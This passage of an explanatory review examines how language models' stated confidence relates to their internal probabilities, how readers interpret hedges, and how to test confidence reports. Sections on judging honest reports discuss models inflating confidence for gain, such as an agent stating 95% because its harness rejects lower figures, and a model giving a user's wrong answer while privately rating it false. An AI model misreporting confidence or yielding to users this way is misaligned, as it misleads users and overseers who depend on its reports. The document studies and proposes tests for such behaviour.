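5. If the model has switched, show the question and the new answer in a fresh conversation without the pushback, and read P(True). A low value suggests that the model gave way without coming to favour the new answer.
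6. Send the same challenge twice more and measure again. Confidence should not keep falling.

The neutral message shows how much confidence changes just because the conversation is longer and the first answer is visible. The investigator can then calculate the implied ratio,

R = odds after the neutral message / odds after the challenge.

R is how many times as common the challenge would have to be after wrong answers to justify the fall. If R is 1, the challenge had no effect. These are invented figures for one question:

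| Confidence in "Canberra" | At first | After the neutral message | After the challenge | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probability | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 6.0 |

The drop in internal probability after a user objects would be reasonable if users objected somewhat more often to wrong answers than to right ones. The drop in stated confidence would be reasonable only if objections were six times as common after wrong answers, so most of the reaction is in the stated confidence. If the two values were reversed, the model would still state high confidence although its internal probability had dropped sharply.

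R from a single question is too noisy to interpret, so the investigator should take the median over several hundred questions, separately for right and wrong answers. The investigator should also count stated figures of 0% and 100% as 1% and 99% to keep the odds finite. If R is about the same for right and wrong answers, the fall doesn't help a user tell them apart. For commercial models that don't expose token probabilities, the investigator can run only a partial version, replacing the option probability with the share of repeated replies to step 4 that choose "Canberra".

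## Measuring how confident readers think the model is

Perceived confidence is the probability a reader gives to the model's answer being right. A model's wording can match its internal confidence and stay consistent under pushback but still mislead, because readers may interpret the same words as different probabilities. If a model with an internal confidence of 0.60 writes "It's probably Canberra", one reader may take that as 60% and another as 85%. Researchers measure perceived confidence by showing people the question and the model's text, without the internal probability, and asking how likely the answer is to be right. The automatic decisiveness scores described earlier are an inexpensive substitute for these ratings.

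### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured internal and perceived confidence in the same answers. The preprint was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). They gave exam questions from MMLU to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and short trivia questions to GPT-4o mini. Internal confidence was the option probability for the exam questions and P(True) for the trivia. They then told each model which answer it had given and asked it to explain that answer.

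In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with the models' explanations and estimated the probability that the model was right. The paper illustrates the method with an invented example in which the model chooses C with an internal confidence of 0.46, a reader estimates a 0.95 probability that C is right, and the correct answer is A.

Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference between the readers' and the model's calibration errors, and the discrimination gap as the difference between their AUROCs. The rows for matched wording come from a second experiment, described below.

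| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC: internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

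With default explanations, readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Readers of the exam answers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy, but the calibration gap was small for the trivia questions.

The choice of questions probably explains some of the overestimation. To cover the whole range of internal confidence, the researchers included more hard questions than a normal sample contains. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the full trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the selected questions, so a reader with an accurate idea of the model's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions. The discrimination gap is less affected, because trusting every answer a little too much doesn't change the AUROC.

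The prompt may also have contributed to the assured tone. It asked the model to explain an answer it had supposedly already given, and a model in that position tends to argue for the answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one cause, along with preference training, which may reward long and convincing explanations.

### Wording and length

The second experiment varied the explanations. Another 179 people read answers of three lengths that said the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for a long explanation, 34 for a short one, and 9 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

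Perceived confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure" for all three models. Long explanations also made readers more confident than short ones, and short ones more confident than a bare statement, but the extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The same hedge can therefore leave readers more or less confident depending on how much text follows it, which a score based on the hedge alone would not reflect.

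Readers agreed only moderately with one another. Steyvers and colleagues averaged each person's ratings for each of the nine versions and correlated these averages between pairs of people. The mean correlation was about 0.55 for the exam questions and 0.34 for the trivia.

### Matching the wording to internal confidence

To test whether better wording would close the gaps, the researchers applied a rule to their existing ratings. For GPT-3.5, the rule assigned "not sure" to answers with an internal confidence of 0.65 or less, "sure" to those above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" to those in between. The researchers kept a rating only if the reader had happened to see the wording that the rule assigned.

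On these ratings, the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.160 to 0.046 and the discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. For PaLM 2, the calibration gap fell by about half and the discrimination gap by about a third. For GPT-4o mini, the readers' calibration error dropped below the model's own, and the discrimination gap halved. A third experiment, in which the exam models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

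The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than these figures, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings used to calculate them. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' AUROC was 0.649 and their calibration error was 0.203, so a little more than half of each gain remained. The readers also saw hedges that were unrelated to the model's confidence, and people who used a model with well-matched hedges for weeks might learn to rely on them more.

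Telling a model to sound unsure can change its answer as well as its tone. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5's explanation of why it was unsure of A, the correct answer, ended by naming D as correct.

Judging the model's confidence more accurately did not lead readers to make better decisions. For the exam questions, readers also had to choose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped readers notice doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to replace them. A reader who could look up the answer might benefit more.

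### Why words transmit probabilities poorly

Readers understood that "not sure" means less than "sure", but people attach quite different probabilities to most hedges. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces figures from an earlier survey:

| Phrase | Median reading | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | ±10.9 |
| Highly likely | 90% | ±8.4 |
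| Likely | 70% | ±11.3 |
| Probably | 70% | ±12.9 |
| About even | 50% | ±4.9 |
| Probably not | 25% | ±14.4 |
| Unlikely | 20% | ±15.0 |
| Almost no chance | 2% | ±17.0 |

If the spread is a standard deviation and the readings roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of readers would place "probably" below 57% or above 83%.

"Possible" is even more ambiguous. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood the word to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Other work finds that interpretations form two clusters, one near zero and one near 50%. Presumably some people take "possible" to mean "can't be ruled out" and others take it to mean "could go either way", so the average matches few people's interpretation.

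How people interpret a confidence phrase also depends on what it describes. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. They also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two are equally common. One explanation is that listeners expect a speaker to soften bad news out of politeness, and they correct for it. A patient might apply the same correction to a chatbot's "possible", although the model may have chosen the word for some other reason.

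### How models use the same words

Readers and models can also assign different probabilities to the same word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, and compared the replies with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher values than people for most of the other expressions. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people.

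Models also treated opposites more symmetrically than people did. People's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96. Asking for an explanation with the number made each model's replies more consistent but increased the differences between models. The prompts gave each expression on its own, so the experiment can't show how models read a hedge about a disease or an election.

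Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words. They gave nine models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates, such as the chance of a flood, and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. A reader making a decision may need to know both, because a forecast of 30% might come from estimates that are all close to 30% or from widely scattered ones.

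The main score, from 0 to 1, measured whether models used stronger phrases for higher values, and it penalized leaving phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its choices were close to the probability ranges that experts assign to the phrases. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, and no other model scored above 0.40. All nine models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving them the exact parameters of each forecast didn't help, so they seem to have difficulty choosing the words.

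The test itself partly explains the low uncertainty scores. Even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a person might also have avoided "highly uncertain". When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57. They tested no human readers, so the study shows which words models choose but not how people would interpret them.

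### Reliance on confident wording in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured how people act on a model's hedge rather than asking them for a probability. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, who did half the task in English and half in the other language. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening of the model's reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

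The researchers also had models answer translated MMLU questions with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt, and measured what share of the replies with strong phrases were wrong. They multiplied this by the share of strong phrases that readers relied on, and called the product the overreliance risk.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong phrases | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
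| GPT-4o's strongly worded replies that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

Hedges are common in Japanese, and 59% of GPT-4o's confidence phrases in that language were weak. Yet the same people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, apparently because common hedges are less informative. A table of hedges based on how English readers interpret them would therefore overstate how much caution Japanese readers take from the words.

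The overreliance risk covers only replies with strong wording, so it doesn't account for how often a model uses such wording in each language. It also combines error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions. The comparison of reliance between languages is firmer because each participant did the task in both.

Models seldom use such phrases unless a prompt asks for them. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements more than on strongly worded ones, so an answer without a hedge already signals high confidence.

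### Corrections buried in long answers

Readers can also miss the doubt a model expresses. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to users who state something false while asking for something else. In one case, a student repeats a false claim and asks for search terms to study it. Replies to such requests averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained words challenging the claim.

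The researchers recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers and assigned each person to one of four kinds of reply: an explicit refutation, an indirect challenge, affirmation followed by an indirect challenge, or affirmation alone. Participants rated the accuracy of five false claims from 1 to 5 before and after reading the replies. To hide the purpose of the study, the researchers asked them to judge the quality of the suggestions and list three search terms they would use.

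Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations reliably lowered belief in the false claims. After an indirect challenge, speakers of both languages rated the claim inaccurate about 29% of the time. After an explicit refutation, they did so only 47% of the time in English and 44% in German.

Chinese speakers' ratings, by contrast, fell significantly only when the reply affirmed the claim first and then challenged it indirectly. This could reflect different habits of reading criticism, but the Chinese participants also had more formal education. With 300 people spread over three languages and four kinds of reply, each group had only about 25 members, and reactions varied widely within groups.

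The experiment measured belief in a claim, not perceived confidence in an answer. The result is still relevant to hedges, because an indirect challenge such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" works much like a hedge. A judge model that reads every line would record the doubt, but a person looking for search terms could easily miss it.

### A small reader study

An investigator can test how readers take a particular model's answers with a few dozen participants and an online form:

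1. Collect 200 answers, half of them right, to questions that most readers can't answer themselves. Record the model's internal confidence in each.
2. Prepare three versions of every answer: the model's own text, the same text with a hedge that matches the internal confidence, and the same text with the internal confidence as a percentage. Keep the length equal. The survey figures above can supply the hedges, such as "probably" for 0.70.
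3. Recruit 60 people and show each of them 40 answers, never the same answer twice, with the three versions mixed. Every version of every answer then gets four ratings.
4. Ask "How likely is it that this answer is correct, from 0 to 100%?" and tell participants not to look anything up.
5. At the end, ask how many of the 40 answers they think were right. This helps to separate general trust in the model from the effect of the wording.
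6. Add a few check items with an obvious rating, such as a reply that declines to answer, and decide beforehand what counts as failing them.

The question in step 4 should refer to the model's answer, because people's confidence in their own final answer can behave differently. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated both. The level of detail at which they saw the model's uncertainty affected their confidence in their own answers, but apparently not in the model's.

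Check items should remove careless participants but keep honest disagreement. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 ratings of hedged answers, using surveys of 105 items that each included five check items. They then discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average that reliable workers gave to each level of confidence, which left 12,762 ratings. This gives a cleaner average for training a scoring program, but it removes much of the variation between readers that a reader study is meant to measure.

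For each version, the investigator calculates the average difference between perceived and internal confidence, the calibration error and the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, but about 0.09 with only 40 answers in total. Recruiting more readers would not reduce this error.

For the percentage version, the investigator can also test the figures the model itself states, and then split the total difference into two parts:

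perceived − internal = (stated − internal) + (perceived − stated).

Suppose the model's internal confidence in "Canberra" is 0.60, it states 95%, and readers on average estimate its confidence at 0.90. The readers' estimate is 0.30 higher than the internal confidence. The model's statement contributes +0.35 to this difference, and the readers contribute −0.05 because they discount the statement slightly. If the model instead states 60% and readers estimate 0.75 on average, the whole difference of 0.15 comes from the readers.

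### When a number serves better than words

A number is usually better than a word when the reader has to act on a threshold, such as deciding whether a 20% chance of error justifies a second opinion, because "unlikely" may not tell them which side of the threshold they are on. The interpretation of a number should also vary less with the seriousness of the subject or the reader's language. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to prefer words while listeners prefer numbers, though speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis also turn to numbers as the consequences become more serious.

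Those advantages depend on the number being informative. If a model writes "95%" after nearly every answer, readers will probably take the figure as a measurement, and "I think" would mislead them less. People also treat round numbers such as 70% as approximate and numbers such as 72% as exact, so a developer should round to the nearest 5 or 10 unless tests show that the model's finer distinctions are informative.

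Words such as "probably" suit answers for which nobody has a trustworthy probability, and readers who find percentages hard to interpret. They also fit better into long answers, where a percentage after every claim would be tiresome. If the estimate is unreliable, a range such as "between 10% and 50%" is likely to be clearer than "somewhat uncertain", given how poorly models used such phrases. A developer can also combine words and numbers, as in "probably (about 70%)", and put the phrase next to the claim it qualifies so that readers don't have to search for it. Steyvers, Rathi and their colleagues tested only words, so a developer would have to add the combination to the reader study as a fourth version to learn whether it works for a particular audience.

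## Judging whether a stated confidence is an honest report

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" an option probability of 0.60 but states 95% confidence, and readers believe the 95%. The readers have the wrong idea of the model's internal confidence, but the gap doesn't prove that the model was dishonest. In Lin and colleagues' sense, an honest report conveys an internal state without misrepresenting it, and a statement can fail to do that for several reasons.

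### Four explanations of a gap

The model may have no access to the probability the investigator measured. For example, the network may compute a probability of 0.60 when it writes "Canberra", but that number may not be available to it when it later writes "95" as its confidence. Ni and colleagues suggest that this may be why token probabilities predicted accuracy better than the models' own "certain" or "uncertain" labels.

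The model may also have information about its confidence but express it badly, as when Qwen3 4B hedged correctly in sentences but chose 5 out of 5 on a rating scale. Or training may have taught the model to write "95%" after most answers because people preferred answers that sounded sure. Finally, the model may misreport to gain something. For example, an agent might state 95% because the program that runs it rejects work with a lower figure.

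Only misreporting for gain is dishonesty in the ordinary sense. The model must have a lower estimate available and state a higher one partly because of the expected benefit.

| Explanation | Test that would single it out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The model predicts its own probabilities no better than a sister model does, and swapping activations between questions doesn't move the figure | Mixed: no self-advantage in the grammar study by Song's team, but swapped activations did move Gemma 3 27B's ratings |
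| Poor reporting | A probe or another reply format does much better on the same answers | Fairly good, mostly from small open models |
| Confident manner | The figure rises after tuning, or with a change of tone or attribution, while the answer stays the same | Good for tuning and attribution |
| Misreporting for gain | The figure follows what the model stands to gain, upwards or downwards, while the answer's probability stays the same | None either way from experiments that offer the model no gain |

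A model may have access to one internal quantity but not another. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then accurately reported those weights, which an outsider could hardly have guessed from the text. The models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training instead of reading them while answering. Either way, the result doesn't show that a model can report the probability of "Canberra", so a test of access has to use the quantity in question.

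Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, argue that the main problem is poor reporting. They trained a model with reinforcement learning to state a confidence p after its answer, and rewarded it with 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²,

which is highest when p = q. The model therefore earns most by stating its true chance of success. Training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed about the same (34.5% before, 35.8% after). The mean squared gap between confidence and outcome fell to 0.166. A model that always stated its overall accuracy would score 0.230, so the new figures also carry information about individual answers.

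Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had, because the network's internal representations changed little. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Before training, the model tended to state high confidence whether its answer was right or wrong, so they infer the existing signal from how little the representations changed. The reward also depended on correctness, so the model may have learned to recognise hard questions without reading its own internal state.

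Poor reporting and a confident manner can produce the same stated confidences, and one may cause the other. An investigator can partly separate them by checking whether the stated confidences rank answers in the same order as the internal probabilities. If a confident manner adds about 20 points to every figure, the order stays the same and a simple correction fixes the calibration. If the model loses information when it puts its confidence into words, some of the order is lost too, and no correction can restore it. If the manner is so strong that the model always says 95%, the result looks the same as a complete loss of information, and an investigator can tell the two apart only by changing the format, tone or training.

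### Testing for misreporting

Most experiments on stated confidence ask questions where the model has nothing to gain from misreporting, so they provide no evidence about whether models misreport deliberately. The closest results concern other behaviour. In Tran's experiment, Qwen2.5 7B gave the user's wrong answer while rating it as probably false. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. Neither experiment tested whether models made false statements because they stood to gain from them.

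An investigator could test this by adding different notices to copies of the conversation after the model has answered "Canberra" but before it is asked for its confidence. One notice says that the program discards answers with stated confidence below 80%. Another says that answers above 80% go to a lengthy audit that delays the task, and a third mentions 80% but attaches no consequence to it. Because the notice comes after the answer, the probability the model gave that answer is the same in every copy.

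A model that always sounds confident would state about 95% each time. A model that adjusts its figure to its own advantage would state a higher one when threatened with rejection and a lower one when threatened with an audit. The neutral copy shows how far mentioning 80% moves the figure. A clear shift would still need a second check, because the model might take the notice as an instruction about what to write. If the model assigned the same answer a low P(True) in a conversation without stakes, that would show it had a lower assessment available.

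### Is the output distribution what the model believes?

Calling a gap between stated confidence and an internal measure a misreport assumes that the internal measure shows what the model believes. Researchers often make this assumption about the output distribution. Ni's team, for example, treat an answer's token probabilities as the model's internal certainty. There are good reasons to do so, because training on text rewards accurate probabilities and the distribution determines what the model writes. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.60 writes it six times in ten. Philosophers have long measured human belief in a similar way, by the bets a person will accept.

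Token probabilities can also predict accuracy better than stated confidence does. Ni and colleagues chose a cut-off that turned each probability into "certain" or "uncertain", then counted how often the labels matched the correctness of the answers. The last column below gives the score for calling every answer uncertain, which follows from the models' accuracy.

| Model | Stated word matches correctness | Token probability matches correctness | Every answer called uncertain |
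|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| ChatGPT | 53% | 67% | 58% |

For the two open models, most of the advantage comes from calling nearly everything uncertain when the model is usually wrong. The two OpenAI models do gain 6 to 10 points over that baseline. The cut-off also came from questions of the same kind with known answers, and the best value differed greatly between question sets. A raw token probability alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is "certain".

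The opposing argument is that the distribution mixes belief with wording and with the habits of the training text. Lin and colleagues pointed out that it splits the probability of one belief among several phrasings. And if people often mistakenly write that Sydney is Australia's capital, a good predictor of text should give "Sydney" some probability, whatever the network represents as true. Kim and Kang also found that the probability of the same answer depends heavily on the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed degree of belief.

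On this view, a model can answer a question about its confidence as people often do. Singh and colleagues cite the philosopher Alex Byrne's account of self-knowledge, in which people find out whether they believe a claim by considering whether it is true. If a model reconsiders the question of Australia's capital and arrives at 95%, it has made a second assessment rather than looked up its earlier 0.60, so the difference doesn't mean it lied about either assessment.

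The two views lead to different judgments when a model's stated confidence is more accurate than its internal probabilities. Suppose a model's answers to a hundred questions each have a probability of 0.60, and the model states 95% confidence in each and gets 95 right. If the distribution is the model's belief, the model overstated its belief every time, even though its statements were useful. To be honest it would have to state 60%, which would leave readers worse informed. This conclusion is uncomfortable but consistent, because a person who claims to be sure while privately in doubt has overclaimed even if they turn out to be right.

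If the distribution is a mixture, the stated 95% may be a better sign of what the model has worked out than the internal 0.60, which may reflect probability split across phrasings or common human errors. But anyone could attribute any gap to the distribution in this way, and then no statement would count as a misreport.

To help decide, the investigator can take more measurements on the same answers by grouping samples by meaning, training a probe, and checking whether the model relies on Canberra in later work, such as planning a visit to the Australian parliament. If these measures all suggest a confidence of about 0.95, the token probability is the outlier and the statement is probably sound. If they all suggest about 0.60, the investigator has found no internal source for the stated 95%, and its accuracy may come from a learned habit. Calibration can't settle the matter, so Tian's finding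 that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities is consistent with both an honest report and a learned habit. Calling the statement a misreport requires several internal measures that agree with one another and differ from it.

### Does a match make a report?

A model's stated confidence can match its internal probability even if the model isn't reporting that probability. Suppose training taught a model to write "60%" after questions about capital cities. If the model also gave "Canberra" a probability of 60% when asked for the capital of Australia, the two figures would match exactly, even if nothing inside the model connected them.

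Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model, to state how consistently it answers. He registered the method and the rules for success before collecting any data. The untrained model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, while a probe on its activations separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.805). The method had five steps:

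1. Sample ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and count the correct ones.
2. Turn the count into a target figure, from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten.
3. Keep only the questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model doesn't train on mistakes.
4. Train the model to write its most common answer followed by the target figure.
5. Train a control model on the same answers with the target figures shuffled among the questions.

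| | Before training | Registered method | Without step 3 | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 1,000 new trivia questions | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 | 0.501 |
| Accuracy, same questions | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% | not given |
| Share of near-maximum figures | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% | not given |
| AUROC, 498 exam questions | 0.535 | not given | 0.616 | 0.523 |

The registered method failed because of step 3, and Cacioli's rules required him to stop. The model had answered 963 questions correctly in all ten attempts and 729 in none, and the filter removed all 729. Almost every remaining target was 95%, so the model learned to write 95%. The failure is evidence about the training data, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could report its own state, because the model saw almost no examples of low confidence.

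Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The new figures separated right from wrong answers much better than before, and better than the entropy of the answer's first token (0.701). The control shows that training on the format alone wasn't enough. But he hadn't registered this version, and he ran it on one model with one random seed. Nearly all the figures were 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time and answers given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so the model had learned to sort answers into two groups but overstated the difference between them. Its trivia accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, so training had changed its answers as well as its figures.

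The rescue is weaker evidence of self-reporting than the paper's title suggests, because the training targets count correct samples and so depend on an answer key. If the model wrongly answered "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its sampling agreement would be 1 but its target would be 5%. The model was therefore learning to predict its accuracy. The count separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999) because it was already based on which samples were correct. Cacioli tested the trained model with greedy decoding, so the results don't show whether its new confidence figures match how consistently it now answers.

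The model may also have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, as Cacioli acknowledges. If it usually fails on questions about minor actors and succeeds on those about capital cities, it can write 5% for the former and 95% for the latter from the topic alone. Anyone with the model's past results could do the same, so the figure would involve no privileged access. The same doubt applies to models trained to hedge according to their own samples.

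An investigator can check for such an association by training a simple classifier on the question text alone and comparing its AUROC with the model's. Singh's team used a similar control on a task in which models had to predict how strongly their stored knowledge resisted a false statement in the prompt. The classifier saw only two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". On one version of the task, it was right 50% of the time, while Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time.

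A stricter test is to change the model's behaviour and check whether its stated confidence changes to match. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" in three samples out of ten and states 30%. The investigator trains it on texts about Australia, with no confidence figures, until it answers "Canberra" nine times in ten. If the stated confidence reflects the model's consistency, it should rise towards 90%. If it depends only on the type of question, it should stay near 30%. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions about itself partly followed a change in its behaviour.

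The difference matters to a user even if both kinds of figure are equally accurate at first, because a learned association can fail when the questions change. This happened on Cacioli's exam questions, where much of the improvement disappeared.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish standards for how their models should express uncertainty, but they define the goal differently. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, admit uncertainty when relevant, and avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". The first requirement is about whether Claude's uncertainty fits the evidence, and the last is about whether its statements match its internal confidence. In the case of the accurate 95%, these two requirements could conflict. The entry gives no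 method for measuring the confidence Claude "actually has".

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, puts more weight on the effect on the user. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to express uncertainty when this would or should influence what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. Models should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

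Ranking the outcomes this way doesn't determine how sure a model must be before it drops the hedge. Suppose a developer gave 4 points for a confident right answer, 3 for a hedged right answer, 2 for no answer, 1 for a hedged wrong answer and 0 for a confident wrong answer. With a chance q of being right, a confident answer would earn 4q on average, a hedged answer 2q + 1, and no answer 2. Answering confidently earns the most when q is above 0.5, and not answering earns the most when q is below it, so a model trained on these scores would have no incentive to hedge. Hedging earns the most only if a confident mistake scores much lower than a hedged one.

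The scores also determine what a signal means. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is below 4/7, or about 57%. A model could follow its training perfectly and leave a 60% answer unmarked, while a reader takes the missing marker as a sign of near certainty.

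According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the wording on uncertainty may have changed. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests models against the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 topics. A grader model is given the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, and scores each reply from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass. GPT-4o passed 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%. The grader can assess whether a hedge suits the situation, but not whether it matches the model's probabilities, because it doesn't have access to them.

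Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the document and says the company will disclose differences in places such as system cards, the reports published with new models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's illustrative review, described earlier, found no calibration figures in developers' public reports. Comparing models' stated confidence with internal measures would go further than publishing such figures. Developers are best placed to do this because they have the token probabilities and activations of models that outsiders can reach only through text.

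### A checklist for relying on a stated figure

Someone who has only a model's answer and a stated confidence such as 95% can work through these steps, stopping when the answer isn't important enough to justify the next one.

1. **See whether the figure varies.** Ask for the model's confidence in several answers of different difficulty, including one it can't know, such as what the user ate yesterday. If nearly every figure is 90% or higher, ignore them all.
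2. **Build a track record.** Check 20 past answers of the same kind that came with a figure of about 95%. If the model's true accuracy were only 80%, it would make at most one mistake in 20 about 7% of the time, so zero or one mistakes is fairly good evidence that it does better than that. Start again when the developer replaces the model or the type of question changes.
3. **Repeat the question in about five fresh conversations.** If the answers differ, give the 95% little weight unless the reply includes a derivation that the user can check. If they are the same, the model may still be repeating an error.
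4. **Ask about the answer neutrally.** In a fresh conversation, present it as "the answer", without praise or doubt, and ask how likely it is to be correct. If the figure is much lower, use the lower one.
5. **Compare it with token probabilities where they are available.** Read them in the prompt that produced the answer. Treat a large gap as a reason to check the answer, since it doesn't prove a misreport.
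6. **Find out what depends on the figure.** If a program accepts or rejects an agent's work according to its stated confidence, use an independent check, because training or the situation may reward a high figure.
7. **Weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of checking.** Use the accuracy from the track record in place of the stated figure. If a mistake costs £200 and a check costs £20, a true accuracy of 95% means an expected loss of £10, and the check isn't worth it. If answers marked 95% have been right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is £40 and the user should check.
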